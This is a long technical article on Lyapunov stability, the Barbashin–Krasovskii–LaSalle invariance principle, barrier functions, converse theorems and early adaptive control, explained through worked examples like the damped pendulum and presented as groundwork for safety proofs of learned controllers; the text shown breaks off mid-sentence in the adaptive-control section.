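# Lyapunov stability and invariance principles for switched and nonlinear systems in safety proofs for learned controllers

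## What a stability proof says about a learned controller

Lyapunov stability theory is the mathematics engineers use to prove how a machine under automatic control will behave over unlimited time. They compute a single number, similar to stored energy, from the machine's state at each moment, and draw conclusions from the fact that it does not rise. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov founded the theory in his 1892 doctoral thesis. Invariance principles extend it to cases where the number stays level for a while, and further extensions cover switched systems, which switch among several laws of motion. Researchers now apply these methods to neural network controllers, which learn their behaviour through training instead of being designed by hand.

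### A pendulum and its controller

A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is enough to introduce the vocabulary. Two numbers fix its condition at any moment, the angle θ from the downward vertical and the angular velocity ω. Together they form the state, x = (θ, ω). In units that make mass, length and gravity equal to one, the state obeys a pair of differential equations,

θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = −sin θ + u,

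where a dot means rate of change and u is the motor's torque. A controller is a rule π that takes in the state and returns a torque, u = π(θ, ω). Substituting the rule into the equations leaves a system with no free input, ẋ = F(x). This is the closed loop: the machine and its controller taken together as one dynamical system. Stability theorems concern F, so the same controller on a heavier pendulum needs a new proof.

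The simplest useful controller here is u = −bω with b > 0, a torque that opposes the motion. Friction in the bearing has the same effect. Either way the closed loop is the damped pendulum,

θ̇ = ω,  ω̇ = −sin θ − bω.

An equilibrium is a state where the closed loop remains if it starts there. The damped pendulum has one hanging straight down (θ = 0, ω = 0) and one balanced upright (θ = π, ω = 0). *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a change of variables moves any equilibrium to the origin, so theorems assume it is there. They also assume that F is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that between any two states F changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Each starting state then has exactly one trajectory.

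A learned controller replaces −bω with a neural network. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many trial runs to raise a numerical reward. In imitation learning, it adjusts them until the network reproduces an expert's commands. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) points out that reinforcement learning gives no formal guarantee about the resulting controller. The consequences of a bad command may also appear only several steps later, so a safety argument has to follow the closed loop through time.

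### What test runs leave open

Suppose an engineer starts the pendulum from a thousand different states and the network brings it to rest every time. These runs alone prove nothing about the infinitely many other starting states, and each run stops after a finite time. In *Aleksandr Lyapunov, the man who created the modern theory of stability*, Hatvani (2019) identifies this time limit as the main difficulty of the subject, because stability compares solutions over infinite intervals, which numerical methods cannot do.

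Random testing supports a statistical claim. If a fraction ε of starting states fail, the chance that N independent random starts all succeed is (1 − ε)^N, or roughly e^(−εN). *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026) applies a bound of this kind with N = 1,000,000. If no run fails, then with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ the failing share is at most about ln(10⁶)/N, or 14 in a million. Up to simulation error, this is a strong result about states drawn at random. But a small region of failing states could remain, and a machine that often enters that region could fail often. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that ordinary testing is very inefficient at finding such rare catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety.

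In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied neural controllers trained by reinforcement learning for highway driving. Exhaustive verification of two of these networks found many counterexamples, which are situations where the network picks an action outside the limits that the safety proof allows. Such an action does not necessarily lead to a collision. The method can find unsafe behaviour that never appears in test runs. The counterexamples point to problems in the training simulator, whose behaviour differed from the written specification. A network can learn habits that are harmless in the simulator but unsafe under the specification, and more runs in that simulator would not reveal them.

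Extending a result from tested states to untested ones requires an assumption about what happens between them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, assume that both the machine and the controller are Lipschitz continuous. If a proof needs some quantity to be negative at every state, and that quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, then a value below −Lτ at one state guarantees that it is negative at every state within distance τ. Enough of these neighbourhoods can cover a whole region, though the number needed grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Without full coverage, the guarantee holds only in the neighbourhoods that have been checked. In *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems* (2026), each sample certifies a small neighbourhood around itself,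 and the probability of covering the whole domain approaches one only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

An engineer who requires a mathematical proof may have to accept a much smaller operating region than statistical verification would give. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026), the statistically verified region was 6.14 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224.04 times as large for a quadrotor.

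### Stability, convergence and invariance

An equilibrium at the origin is stable if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the origin stays within ε of it for all later time. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all trajectories that start close enough converge to it. For a marble in a frictionless bowl, resting at the bottom is a stable equilibrium but not an asymptotically stable one.

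The second definition needs both halves because convergence does not imply stability. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare mention nonlinear systems that converge without being stable. One example is a point moving on a circle by the rule θ̇ = 1 − cos θ. It always moves forward except at θ = 0, so every trajectory converges there. But a point that starts slightly past zero travels all the way round the circle first. A learned controller that recovered from small errors this way would pass any test that checked only the machine's final state.

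The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the equilibrium. A set is forward invariant if no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. For most nonlinear systems, nobody can write down the trajectories, so convergence and invariance can't be checked directly. Lyapunov's method can prove both without solving for the trajectories.

### Lyapunov's theorem

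The idea came from mechanics. Joseph-Louis Lagrange stated that a mechanical system without friction is stable where its potential energy is at a minimum. Lagrange's proof covered only minima identifiable from the second-order terms of a series expansion, as Leine (2009) recounts in *The historical development of classical stability concepts*. Peter Gustav Lejeune Dirichlet later gave a short general proof from the conservation of energy. According to Hatvani, Lyapunov realised that Dirichlet's argument works for any system of differential equations, with any "energy-like" function in place of the energy. Loria and Panteley (2017), in *Stability, as told by its developers*, complain that second-hand citation has since blurred the basic concepts, so the conditions are worth stating in full.

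Let D be an open region around the origin, let F(0) = 0, and let V be a continuously differentiable function on D with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state. Write V̇(x) = ∇V(x)·F(x) for the rate at which V changes along the trajectory through x. Then:

- if V̇(x) ≤ 0 throughout D, the origin is stable;
- if V̇(x) < 0 at every state in D except the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable.

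A function that meets the stricter condition is a strict Lyapunov function, and one that meets only the weaker condition is a weak Lyapunov function. The formula for V̇ contains the state and the law of motion but no solution of the equations, so an engineer can check its sign at each state without simulating the system.

The proof uses the sublevel sets of V. The sublevel set at height c contains all states where V is at most c. For any ε small enough that the ball of radius ε around the origin fits inside D, V is positive on the ball's surface and, because it is continuous, has a minimum m > 0 there. V is close to zero near the origin, so some smaller ball of radius δ contains only states with V < m. V never increases along a trajectory, so a trajectory that starts in the smaller ball cannot reach the surface of the larger one, where V is at least m. It stays within ε of the origin, as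 stability requires.

Suppose V̇ is strictly negative away from the origin. Along a trajectory, V decreases but cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay forever in a closed shell of states that excludes the origin. On that shell, V̇ has a negative maximum, −γ. V would then fall by at least γ per unit of time and eventually become negative, which is impossible. Therefore c = 0, and the state converges to the origin.

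The same argument shows that any bounded sublevel set of V inside D on which V̇ < 0 away from the origin is an estimate of the region of attraction. Tedrake (2024) works through the system ẋ = −x + x³ with V = x²/2 in the MIT course notes *Underactuated Robotics*. Here V̇ = −x² + x⁴, which is negative for 0 < |x| < 1, so every trajectory that starts between −1 and 1 converges to zero. In more dimensions, the region where V̇ is negative usually has a different shape from the sublevel sets, and a trajectory may leave it while V is still falling, so the estimate must be a sublevel set that lies entirely inside the region. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) uses this method for a neural network that holds an iron ball at a chosen height.

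Under the theorem, a suitable V proves stability, but failing to find one does not show that a closed loop is unstable. Lyapunov gave no general method for finding V, and Hatvani quotes the Soviet mathematician Yevgenii Barbashin, who called the search "a mixture of fortune and art". Once someone has found V and checked the inequalities, V serves as a certificate, because anyone can check them again without knowing where it came from. V can therefore come from a training procedure as well as from a mathematician.

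### Staying safe, returning, and tolerating errors

A proof about a learned controller may establish that the state stays in a safe set, that it returns to the target, or that it does so despite errors. Papers can call any of these "safe", but each needs different evidence. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) borrows computer science's distinction between safety, which means that bad things never happen, and liveness, which means that good things eventually do. In these terms, forward invariance is a safety property and asymptotic stability is a liveness property.

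To prove that a system stays in a set, it is enough to check the boundary. Suppose the safe set consists of all states where some smooth function B is at most zero. Mitio Nagumo proved the central result in 1942, in a German paper that Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In the modern form of his result, the set is forward invariant exactly when Ḃ ≤ 0 at every state where B = 0, so B may rise or fall freely inside the set.

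The boundary test requires two regularity conditions. First, the gradient of B must not vanish on the boundary. Suppose B = x³, so that the safe set is x ≤ 0, and ẋ = 1. At the boundary Ḃ = 3x²ẋ = 0, which passes the test, but the state still leaves the safe set. Second, the dynamics must be Lipschitz continuous. If B = x and ẋ = 3x^(2/3), the velocity at the boundary is zero, but x = t³ is a solution that starts there and leaves. A controller that switches abruptly between commands may violate the second condition, because its closed loop may not even be continuous.

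A Lyapunov function can also prove safety if one of its sublevel sets lies inside the safe set. Ames and colleagues consider this stronger than safety requires, because it makes every smaller sublevel set invariant too. Safety does not imply convergence. Without damping, the pendulum swings forever at constant energy, so it stays inside a forward invariant set but never comes to rest. Prebet and colleagues prove that a car obeying their control limits avoids collisions however long the trip lasts, but their theorem does not cover whether the car arrives. Proving convergence requires either a strict Lyapunov function or a weak one combined with an invariance principle, a theorem that locates where trajectories end up when V never increases.

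Errors call for a still stronger condition. If Ḃ is zero somewhere on the boundary, any outward disturbance at that point, however small, pushes the state out of the safe set. *Nagumo's Theorem for Dubovitskij-Miljutin Tangent Cones* (2025) therefore studies a strict form of invariance that survives small perturbations. Ames and colleagues extend the inequality beyond the boundary, so that B must decrease when the state is outside the safe set, and a state that noise has pushed out moves back toward the set.

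In Tedrake's one-dimensional system, one of the three claims can fail while another still holds. With an unknown constant push α, where |α| < 1/4, the system becomes ẋ = −x + x³ + α. A nonzero α moves the equilibrium away from zero, so the state no longer converges to the origin. The set V ≤ 1/3 is still forward invariant, because V̇ = −2/9 ± α√(2/3) on its boundary, which is negative for every allowed α. The much smaller set V ≤ 1/32 is not forward invariant, because at x = 1/4 a push close to the maximum makes V rise. So a certificate for the undisturbed system can still prove safety under a disturbance even when it no longer proves convergence. Input-to-state stability makes this kind of tolerance precise by bounding the state by a fading effect of its starting value plus a term that grows with the largest disturbance.

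### The pendulum's energy

For the damped pendulum the natural candidate is the mechanical energy, shifted so that it is zero at the bottom:

V = 1 − cos θ + ω²/2.

For angles strictly between −π and π it is positive everywhere except at the hanging equilibrium. Its rate of change is

V̇ = ω sin θ + ω(−sin θ − bω) = −bω²,

which is never positive. Lyapunov's theorem therefore makes the hanging position stable. The sublevel sets add a safety result. The upright position at rest has energy 2, so a pendulum that starts between −π and π with less energy than that never swings over the top.

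Lyapunov's theorem with energy as V does not prove that the pendulum converges to the origin. Energy is only a weak Lyapunov function here, because V̇ = 0 whenever ω = 0, whatever the angle, and this happens at the end of every swing. The convergence proof needs a positive γ that sets a minimum rate of fall for V throughout a shell of states around the origin, and no such γ exists because the shell contains points where V̇ = 0. We know from experience that a pendulum with friction comes to rest at the bottom, but the theorem with this V does not exclude a trajectory whose energy levels off at a positive value.

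## 1952–1968: The invariance principle of Barbashin, Krasovskii and LaSalle

In 1952 the Soviet mathematicians Yevgenii Barbashin and Nikolai Krasovskii published a theorem that completes the pendulum proof. They examined the states where V̇ = 0. A damped pendulum passes through such a state at the end of every swing, but gravity immediately sets it moving again and friction removes more energy. If the only trajectory that can stay among these states is the equilibrium itself, the energy cannot level off at a positive value. The American mathematician Joseph LaSalle later generalized this observation into a principle about where trajectories end up.

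### From the 1952 theorem to LaSalle's

The 1952 theorem, which Loria and Panteley translate from the Russian, assumes a function V that is zero at the origin, positive elsewhere, and grows without bound as the state moves away in any direction. It also assumes that V̇, the derivative of V along trajectories, is negative outside some set of states and at most zero inside it. If, for every c > 0, no trajectory stays forever in the part of that set where V = c, then the origin is asymptotically stable and every trajectory converges to it.

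Convergence from everywhere depends on V growing without bound. Barbashin and Krasovskii showed this in the same paper with the system

ẋ = −2x/(1 + x²)² + 2y,  ẏ = −(2x + 2y)/(1 + x²)²

and the function V = y² + x²/(1 + x²). Here V̇ is negative everywhere except at the origin. But the second term of V never reaches 1, however large x becomes, so the larger sublevel sets stretch out to infinity. A trajectory that starts at x = 1, y = 3 stays above the curve y = 2 + 1/(1 + x²) and moves to the right forever. V falls the whole time while the state runs away.

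Krasovskii extended the theorem in a 1959 book to laws of motion that are periodic in time. LaSalle, then at the Research Institute for Advanced Studies in Baltimore, published a version in 1960 that also covers trajectories converging to a set larger than a single equilibrium. Loria and Panteley remark that LaSalle gave no credit to Barbashin and Krasovskii. In *Applications of Liapunov Stability Theory to Control Systems*, a lecture at an IBM symposium in October 1964, LaSalle acknowledged that Soviet researchers had a "virtual monopoly" on Lyapunov's method for over a decade after the war, but described this theorem as "based on ideas of my own". Many textbooks now name the theorem after all three.

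The 1964 lecture also dropped the requirement that V be positive. It derived the classical theorems on stability and instability from this more general result and Lyapunov's original stability theorem. *An Invariance Principle in the Theory of Stability* (LaSalle, 1966) derived them all from one statement. A journal article, *Stability theory for ordinary differential equations*, followed in 1968.

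### The principle

A set is invariant if the trajectory through each of its states stays in the set for all past and future time. Forward invariance requires this only for future time. A trajectory approaches a set if its distance from the set tends to zero.

Let ẋ = F(x) be a closed loop with F Lipschitz continuous, and let Ω be a closed, bounded, forward invariant set. Let V be a continuously differentiable function with V̇(x) ≤ 0 throughout Ω. Define

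- E, the set of states in Ω where V̇ = 0;
- M, the largest invariant set contained in E.

Then every trajectory that starts in Ω approaches M as t → ∞.

M consists of all complete trajectories that never leave E. To find M, an engineer assumes that V̇ stays at zero and uses the equations of motion to work out what else must be true.

The principle proves convergence to M, which does not by itself imply stability, as the example of the point travelling round the circle showed. If M is just the origin and V is positive at every other nearby state, the origin is also stable by Lyapunov's theorem. It is therefore asymptotically stable, and Ω lies in its region of attraction. LaSalle also proved a version without the positivity condition. If a bounded region where V < c contains M, and V̇ ≤ 0 there, then M attracts every trajectory from that region. M is also stable if V is constant on the boundary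 of M, which is always true when M is a single point.

### The proof

Let x(t) be a trajectory that starts in Ω. A state p is a limit point of the trajectory if x(tₙ) → p for some sequence of times tₙ → ∞. The limit set L is the set of all such points. The proof shows that L lies inside M.

L is non-empty and compact (closed and bounded). The trajectory stays in the bounded set Ω, so any sequence of its states at times tending to infinity has a convergent subsequence, whose limit belongs to L. A limit of limit points is a limit point, so L is closed, and it is bounded because Ω is. The trajectory also approaches L. Otherwise it would be at least some distance ε > 0 from L at arbitrarily late times, and a convergent subsequence of those states would have a limit outside L, contradicting the definition of L.

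L is also invariant. Write φ(s, p) for the state that the closed loop reaches s units of time after p, or occupied before p if s is negative. For any fixed s,

x(tₙ + s) = φ(s, x(tₙ)).

Solutions depend continuously on their starting states, so the right-hand side tends to φ(s, p) as n grows. The left-hand side is a sequence of states on the original trajectory at times that go to infinity, so φ(s, p) is a limit point too, and the whole trajectory through p stays in L.

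V is constant on L. It never increases along x(t), and it is bounded below because it is continuous on a closed and bounded set, so V(x(t)) converges to some number c. Each point p in L is the limit of x(tₙ) for some sequence of times tₙ → ∞, so V(p) = c by continuity.

Finally, the trajectory through any point of L stays in L, where V equals c, so the derivative of V along it is zero. Every point of L therefore belongs to E. Since L is an invariant subset of E, it lies inside M, and x(t) approaches M.

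A controller on a digital computer usually acts in discrete steps, x(n+1) = T(x(n)), which require a slightly different argument. Mei and Bullo (2017) give the full proof in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*. Two states can have the same successor, so T may have no inverse, and the proof can't simply follow a trajectory backward in time. If x(nₖ) → p, Mei and Bullo instead take the preceding states x(nₖ − 1), which are bounded, and choose a subsequence that converges to some state z. T is continuous, so T(z) = p, and every limit point therefore has a predecessor in the limit set. The argument is elementary enough that computer-checked versions now exist.

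### Why the pendulum comes to rest

The damped pendulum has energy V = 1 − cos θ + ω²/2, with V̇ = −bω². For any c < 2, let Ω be the set of states with |θ| < π and V ≤ c. In Ω, 1 − cos θ ≤ c < 2, so θ stays a fixed distance from ±π, and |ω| ≤ √(2c). Ω is therefore closed and bounded, and it is forward invariant because the energy never increases.

E consists of the states in Ω with ω = 0. If a trajectory stays in E, then ω and ω̇ are always zero, so the equation ω̇ = −sin θ − bω reduces to sin θ = 0. In Ω this holds only at θ = 0. M is therefore the origin alone, and every trajectory that starts with V < 2 and |θ| < π converges to the origin, where the pendulum hangs at rest.

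The principle also covers a pendulum that starts with enough energy to go over the top. If angles that differ by a full turn count as the same position, the states with V ≤ c form a bounded set for every c. M then contains two states, hanging at rest and balanced upright at rest. LaSalle notes that limit sets are connected, so a bounded trajectory cannot keep moving back and forth between two isolated points of M. The pendulum therefore converges to one of these two states, whatever its starting energy.

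A function that takes negative values can even prove that a system escapes. LaSalle's 1964 lecture used a mass on a spring whose force weakens on one side, which in simple units obeys ẍ + βẋ + x + x² = 0 with β > 0. The energy V = ẋ²/2 + x²/2 + x³/3 falls at the rate βẋ². The only equilibrium besides the origin is at x = −1, where V = 1/6. The states with V < 1/6 form two separate pieces, one on each side of x = −1. The right-hand piece is bounded and the origin is the only equilibrium in it, so every trajectory there converges to the origin. The left-hand piece contains no equilibrium. A trajectory there cannot cross into the other piece, and it cannot approach x = −1 because its energy is already below 1/6 and never rises, so it must go to infinity.

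### A controller that settles in the wrong place

M can also contain resting states that the designer did not intend. Loria and Panteley give an example in which a motor must hold a frictionless pendulum at a chosen angle θ_d without knowing its mass. With the true mass, the length and gravity all equal to one, the controller applies the torque

u = −k_p(θ − θ_d) − k_d ω + m̂ sin θ,

where k_p and k_d are positive constants and m̂ is its current estimate of the mass. The last term is meant to cancel gravity. The estimate changes while the machine runs, according to m̂̇ = −ω sin θ. This makes m̂ a third state variable, so the closed loop still has a fixed law of motion.

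The function

V = ω²/2 + k_p(θ − θ_d)²/2 + (m̂ − 1)²/2

satisfies V̇ = −k_d ω² and grows without bound in all three variables. Every trajectory is therefore bounded, and the target is stable. But if ω stays zero, the equations require only that

(m̂ − 1) sin θ = k_p(θ − θ_d),

and this has a whole curve of solutions. For a target of 45°, one of them is a pendulum at rest at 90° with m̂ = 1 + k_pπ/4. The error in the estimated mass exactly balances the error in the angle. V̇ is zero there, so the controller never corrects either error.

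If the designer knows the mass and replaces the last term with the constant torque sin θ_d, the condition for staying at rest becomes k_p(θ − θ_d) = sin θ_d − sin θ. The sines never differ by more than the angles do, so the target is the only solution when k_p > 1. The matching energy function then proves convergence from every starting state. Both designs give V̇ = −k_d ω², and their proofs differ only in the calculation of M.

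### Linear systems and observability

When the closed loop is linear, ẋ = Ax with A an n × n matrix, finding M is a matter of algebra. The natural candidate is V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric, positive definite matrix, meaning that xᵀPx > 0 for every x ≠ 0. Lyapunov had already settled the strict case in 1892, as Kellett (2015), in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, recounts. The origin is asymptotically stable exactly when, for any positive definite Q, the equation

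AᵀP + PA = −Q

has a positive definite solution P. In that case V̇ = −xᵀQx, which is negative away from the origin.

For a weak Lyapunov function, replace Q with CᵀC, where C may have fewer rows than there are state variables. Then V̇ = −|Cx|², and E is the set of states with Cx = 0. Suppose a trajectory stays in E. Differentiating Cx(t) = 0 repeatedly gives

Cx = 0, CAx = 0, …, CAⁿ⁻¹x = 0.

Higher powers of A add no new conditions, because each is a linear combination of the first n powers. So M is the set of states that satisfy all n equations, and it contains only the origin exactly when the matrix with blocks C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹ has rank n. The pair (C, A) is then called observable, which means that the output Cx over any short interval determines the state. A positive definite P with AᵀP + PA = −CᵀC therefore proves asymptotic stability if (C, A) is observable.

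For small swings of the pendulum, sin θ ≈ θ, and

A = [0 1; −1 −b],  C = [0 √b],

with P equal to half the identity matrix. The rows C and CA = [−√b −b√b] have determinant b. The pair is observable for every b > 0, so the velocity reveals the angle.

Two unconnected pendulums with friction on only one fail the test, because the second can swing forever without moving the first, and the total energy levels off. If a spring joins two identical pendulums, every motion of the pair moves the damped one, so its friction brings both to rest.

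### No rate and no margin

The proof gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. For the pendulum, E is the line ω = 0 for every b > 0, so the same argument covers b = 1 and b = 0.001. But small swings decay like e^(−bt/2), about a thousand times more slowly when b = 0.001. The argument also works for a friction torque of −ω³, since V̇ = −ω⁴, but the amplitude then shrinks only like 1/√t, which is slower than any exponential.

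Nor does the weak function show how large an error the closed loop can tolerate. Let a disturbance torque d act on the pendulum. The energy then changes at the rate

V̇ = −bω² + ωd,

which is positive whenever ω has the same sign as d and is smaller in size than |d|/b. This happens at every angle, including states far from the origin. However small the disturbance, every energy level between 0 and 2 contains states where V rises, so V alone cannot show that the disturbed pendulum stays near the bottom.

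A strict Lyapunov function for the same pendulum removes both defects. Add a small multiple of ω sin θ to the energy:

W = 1 − cos θ + ω²/2 + εω sin θ.

Differentiating along the undisturbed closed loop gives

Ẇ = −ε sin²θ − εbω sin θ − (b − ε cos θ)ω².

The new first term penalises an angle away from the bottom even when the pendulum is momentarily still. Since cos θ ≤ 1, Ẇ is at most

−[ε sin²θ + εbω sin θ + (b − ε)ω²].

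The bracket is a quadratic expression in sin θ and ω. It is positive unless both are zero, provided that ε > 0 and ε(b − ε) > ε²b²/4. Dividing by ε and rearranging gives the condition

0 < ε < b/(1 + b²/4).

The right-hand side has a maximum of 1, reached at b = 2. With ε below 1, W is positive for |θ| < π except at the origin, so W is a strict Lyapunov function on that range of angles.

For b = 1 the limit is ε < 0.8, and ε = 1/2 is a convenient choice. For small swings, W ≈ (θ² + θω + ω²)/2 and Ẇ ≈ −W. W therefore falls like e^(−t), and the distance from rest like e^(−t/2), which is the true rate. The same choice gives a margin. Write r² = sin²θ + ω². With the disturbance torque included,

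Ẇ ≤ −r²/4 + 1.12 r|d|,

which is negative whenever r is more than about 4.5|d|. A torque of at most 0.01 cannot make W rise unless r is already below about 0.045. As long as the state stays in a sublevel set of W inside |θ| < π, the disturbance can only keep it moving within a small neighbourhood of rest. With b = 0.001 and ε = b/2, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 2,000|d|. The weaker friction leaves the invariance argument unchanged but costs almost the entire margin.

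### Strict functions always exist

Finding the term ω sin θ took some ingenuity, and a more complicated closed loop may not suggest such a term. Converse theorems guarantee that a strict Lyapunov function exists whenever there is asymptotic stability.

The Uruguayan mathematician José Luis Massera proved the first general converse for asymptotic stability in 1949. For a time-invariant system his function is

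V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ,

which adds up a measure of the state's distance from the origin over the whole future trajectory. Starting a moment later removes the first slice of the integral, so V̇(x) = −α(|x|), which is negative away from the origin. The hard part is to choose α so that the integral converges and V is differentiable. For ẋ = −x with α(r) = r², the trajectory is xe^(−τ) and the integral is x²/2, the usual choice.

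Massera first assumed that the law of motion F is continuously differentiable. In papers submitted less than two months apart in 1955, he and Jaroslav Kurzweil weakened this assumption to continuity and obtained an infinitely differentiable V. According to Kellett, Massera still assumed that each starting state has only one trajectory. Kurzweil allowed several and took the largest value of the integral over all of them. A closed loop with a neural network therefore has a smooth strict Lyapunov function if F is continuous and the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

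The converse theorem for stability alone is weaker than the one for asymptotic stability. Kellett notes that a time-invariant system with a stable equilibrium may have no time-independent Lyapunov function. An engineer can therefore count on a time-independent certificate only if the closed loop also converges to the equilibrium.

The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov found a function that covers the entire region of attraction. It satisfies an equation of the form

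V̇ = −g(x)(1 − V),

where g is positive away from the origin, and V tends to 1 at the edge of the region. For Tedrake's system ẋ = −x + x³, the function V = x² gives V̇ = −2x²(1 − x²), so it solves the equation with g = 2x². V reaches 1 at x = ±1, exactly where the region of attraction ends. The equation rarely has such a neat solution, although the freedom to choose g has made it useful in many cases.

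Massera's formula contains the trajectories φ(τ, x), which Lyapunov's method was meant to avoid computing. The converse theorems therefore prove that a strict Lyapunov function exists but do not give a practical way to find one. LaSalle observed in 1964 that people knew very little about how to generate Lyapunov functions by computer for a general class of systems.

If the invariance principle proves asymptotic stability from a weak V and the calculation of M, the converse theorems guarantee that a strict function exists, and so the system has some margin against small persistent disturbances. The size of that margin remains unknown until someone writes down a strict function and computes the margin from it, as with W above.

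### When the law of motion changes with time

The invariance step in the proof relied on x(tₙ + s) = φ(s, x(tₙ)), which holds because a later state of the closed loop depends only on the present state and the elapsed time. The step can fail if a controller's gains follow a schedule, or if an outside process keeps changing the controller's weights, because the later state then also depends on tₙ itself.

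LaSalle's counterexample is a mass on a spring with damping that grows exponentially:

ẍ + (2 + e^t)ẋ + x = 0.

With y = ẋ and V = (x² + y²)/2, the energy changes at the rate V̇ = −(2 + e^t)y², which is never positive. If the invariance principle applied, the calculation would run exactly as for the pendulum. Staying at y = 0 would require x = 0, and every trajectory would converge to the origin. But x = 1 + e^(−t) is a solution. Its derivatives are ẋ = −e^(−t) and ẍ = e^(−t), so the left-hand side becomes

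e^(−t) − 2e^(−t) − 1 + 1 + e^(−t) = 0.

The mass slowly approaches x = 1 and never returns to the origin. Its energy decreases from 2.5 at time zero and converges to 1/2.

The limit set of this solution is the single state (1, 0), which is not invariant. A mass released at rest from x = 1 at any time accelerates toward the origin, because the spring pulls it and there is no drag at zero speed. But the damping grows with time, so a mass released later moves more slowly.

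LaSalle proved that the velocity y still tends to zero whenever the damping p(t) stays above some δ > 0. The total loss of energy is finite, so the integral of y² over all time is finite. The derivative of y² has an upper bound, because damping can only reduce the speed and the spring force is bounded. Since y² cannot rise quickly and has a finite integral, it must tend to zero. The trajectory therefore approaches the set where V̇ = 0, but without invariance the argument does not prove that it converges to the origin.

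An upper limit on the damping restores the full result. If δ ≤ p(t) ≤ m, then y → 0 implies that the damping force p(t)y also tends to zero, so the trajectory increasingly resembles that of an undamped spring, ẋ = y, ẏ = −x. Earlier work by Lawrence Markus, Zdzisław Opial and Taro Yoshizawa shows that the limit set is invariant under these equations, and an undamped spring can remain at y = 0 only at the origin. In the counterexample, p(t)y = −(2 + e^t)e^(−t) tends to −1, which balances the spring force at x = 1.

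Laws that repeat periodically also keep a form of invariance, because the trajectory can return near a limit point at the same phase of the cycle. LaSalle's example is a spring whose stiffness oscillates,

ẏ = −(a + cos t)x − βy/2,  ẋ = y,

with V = [x² + y²/(a + cos t)]/2. If a > 1 and β√(a² − 1) > 1, V never rises and every trajectory converges to the origin. For a = 2 this requires β above about 0.58. Balan (2008), in *An Extension of Barbashin–Krasovskii–LaSalle Theorem to a Class of Nonautonomous Systems*, treats another exception, in which the law may vary with time elsewhere but is fixed on the set where V̇ = 0. Switching between laws needs separate invariance principles, which researchers developed in the 2000s.

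Time variation can also destroy the margin that the converse theorems guarantee for a fixed law. Loria and Panteley describe an example that Panteley and Andrew Teel worked out in 1998. Let a(t) = 1/(t + 1), and let ẋ = −x when |x| ≤ a(t). Outside that range, the state moves toward zero at speed a(t). Every trajectory converges to the origin. But if any constant δ > 0 is added to ẋ, a(t) is below δ after time 1/δ, so a state that is then positive and outside the range moves away from the origin and goes to infinity.

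## 1960s–2000: Early learning controllers, disturbances and input-to-state stability

Adaptive controllers, the first controllers to learn while running, keep adjusting their own parameters to reduce the difference between a machine's actual and desired motion. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the field to 1950s autopilots for high-performance aircraft, which flew in such varied conditions that fixed settings were too limiting. The adjustable parameters become extra state variables of the closed loop, like the mass estimate in Loria and Panteley's pendulum. A wrong parameter may not affect the motion, so the natural Lyapunov function is usually weak, and proofs rely on the invariance principle or a substitute for it.

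### Learning a single gain

In 1958 Whitaker and colleagues proposed a method later called the MIT rule, which moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest. This is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks. The rule can make the closed loop unstable, especially when the adjustment lags well behind the measured error. In *Adaptive Control*, Åström (2018) sums up the attitude of the time as "Develop an idea, hack a system and fly it!" and lists the crash of an X-15 rocket plane on 15 November 1967 among the disasters in flight tests. From the mid-1960s, Parks and others instead chose a Lyapunov function first, then picked an adjustment rule that would keep it from rising.

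The method already works on a machine with one state variable, ẋ = ax + u, where a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, x grows when left alone. The controller applies u = −kx and adjusts its gain k while it runs:

ẋ = ax − kx,  k̇ = γx²,

where γ > 0 sets the speed of learning. The gain rises for as long as x differs from zero. Choose any constant k* above a, and let

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2γ).

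Then

V̇ = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x²,

which is never positive. The designer does not need to know k*, because it appears only in the proof.

V̇ is zero whenever x = 0, for every gain k, so V is only a weak Lyapunov function. Its sublevel sets are still forward invariant, and they are bounded because V grows without bound in both variables. Every point on the line x = 0 is an equilibrium, so the largest invariant set M is the entire line. The invariance principle therefore proves that x → 0 but does not determine the limit of k. That limit exists because k never decreases and V keeps it bounded.

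The limit of k depends on the initial state. The quantity γx² + (k − a)² has derivative zero, so each trajectory follows an ellipse centred at x = 0, k = a. If a = γ = 1, k(0) = 0 and x(0)² = 3, the quantity equals 4, and k rises towards 3 as x tends to zero. If x(0)² = 8 instead, k tends to 4. The limit changes although a is 1 in both cases, so the controller stabilises the machine without identifying a.

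The ellipse also shows how large x gets during learning. While k is below a, x grows, and x² peaks at x(0)² + (a − k(0))²/γ. With a = γ = 1 and k(0) = 0, a starting error of 0.001 grows to about 1 before it shrinks. The state returns to the target but violates a safety requirement such as |x| ≤ 0.5 on the way. Raising γ to 100 cuts the peak error to about 0.1.

The rule also depends on knowing which way the command pushes the machine. If ẋ = ax + bu with b negative, raising k makes the growth worse. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois, *Adaptive Control*, record a conjecture by Morse that no controller could stabilise this machine without knowing the sign of b, and its disproof by Nussbaum in 1983. One controller of Nussbaum's type is u = k² cos(k) x with k̇ = x². Since x² dt = dk,

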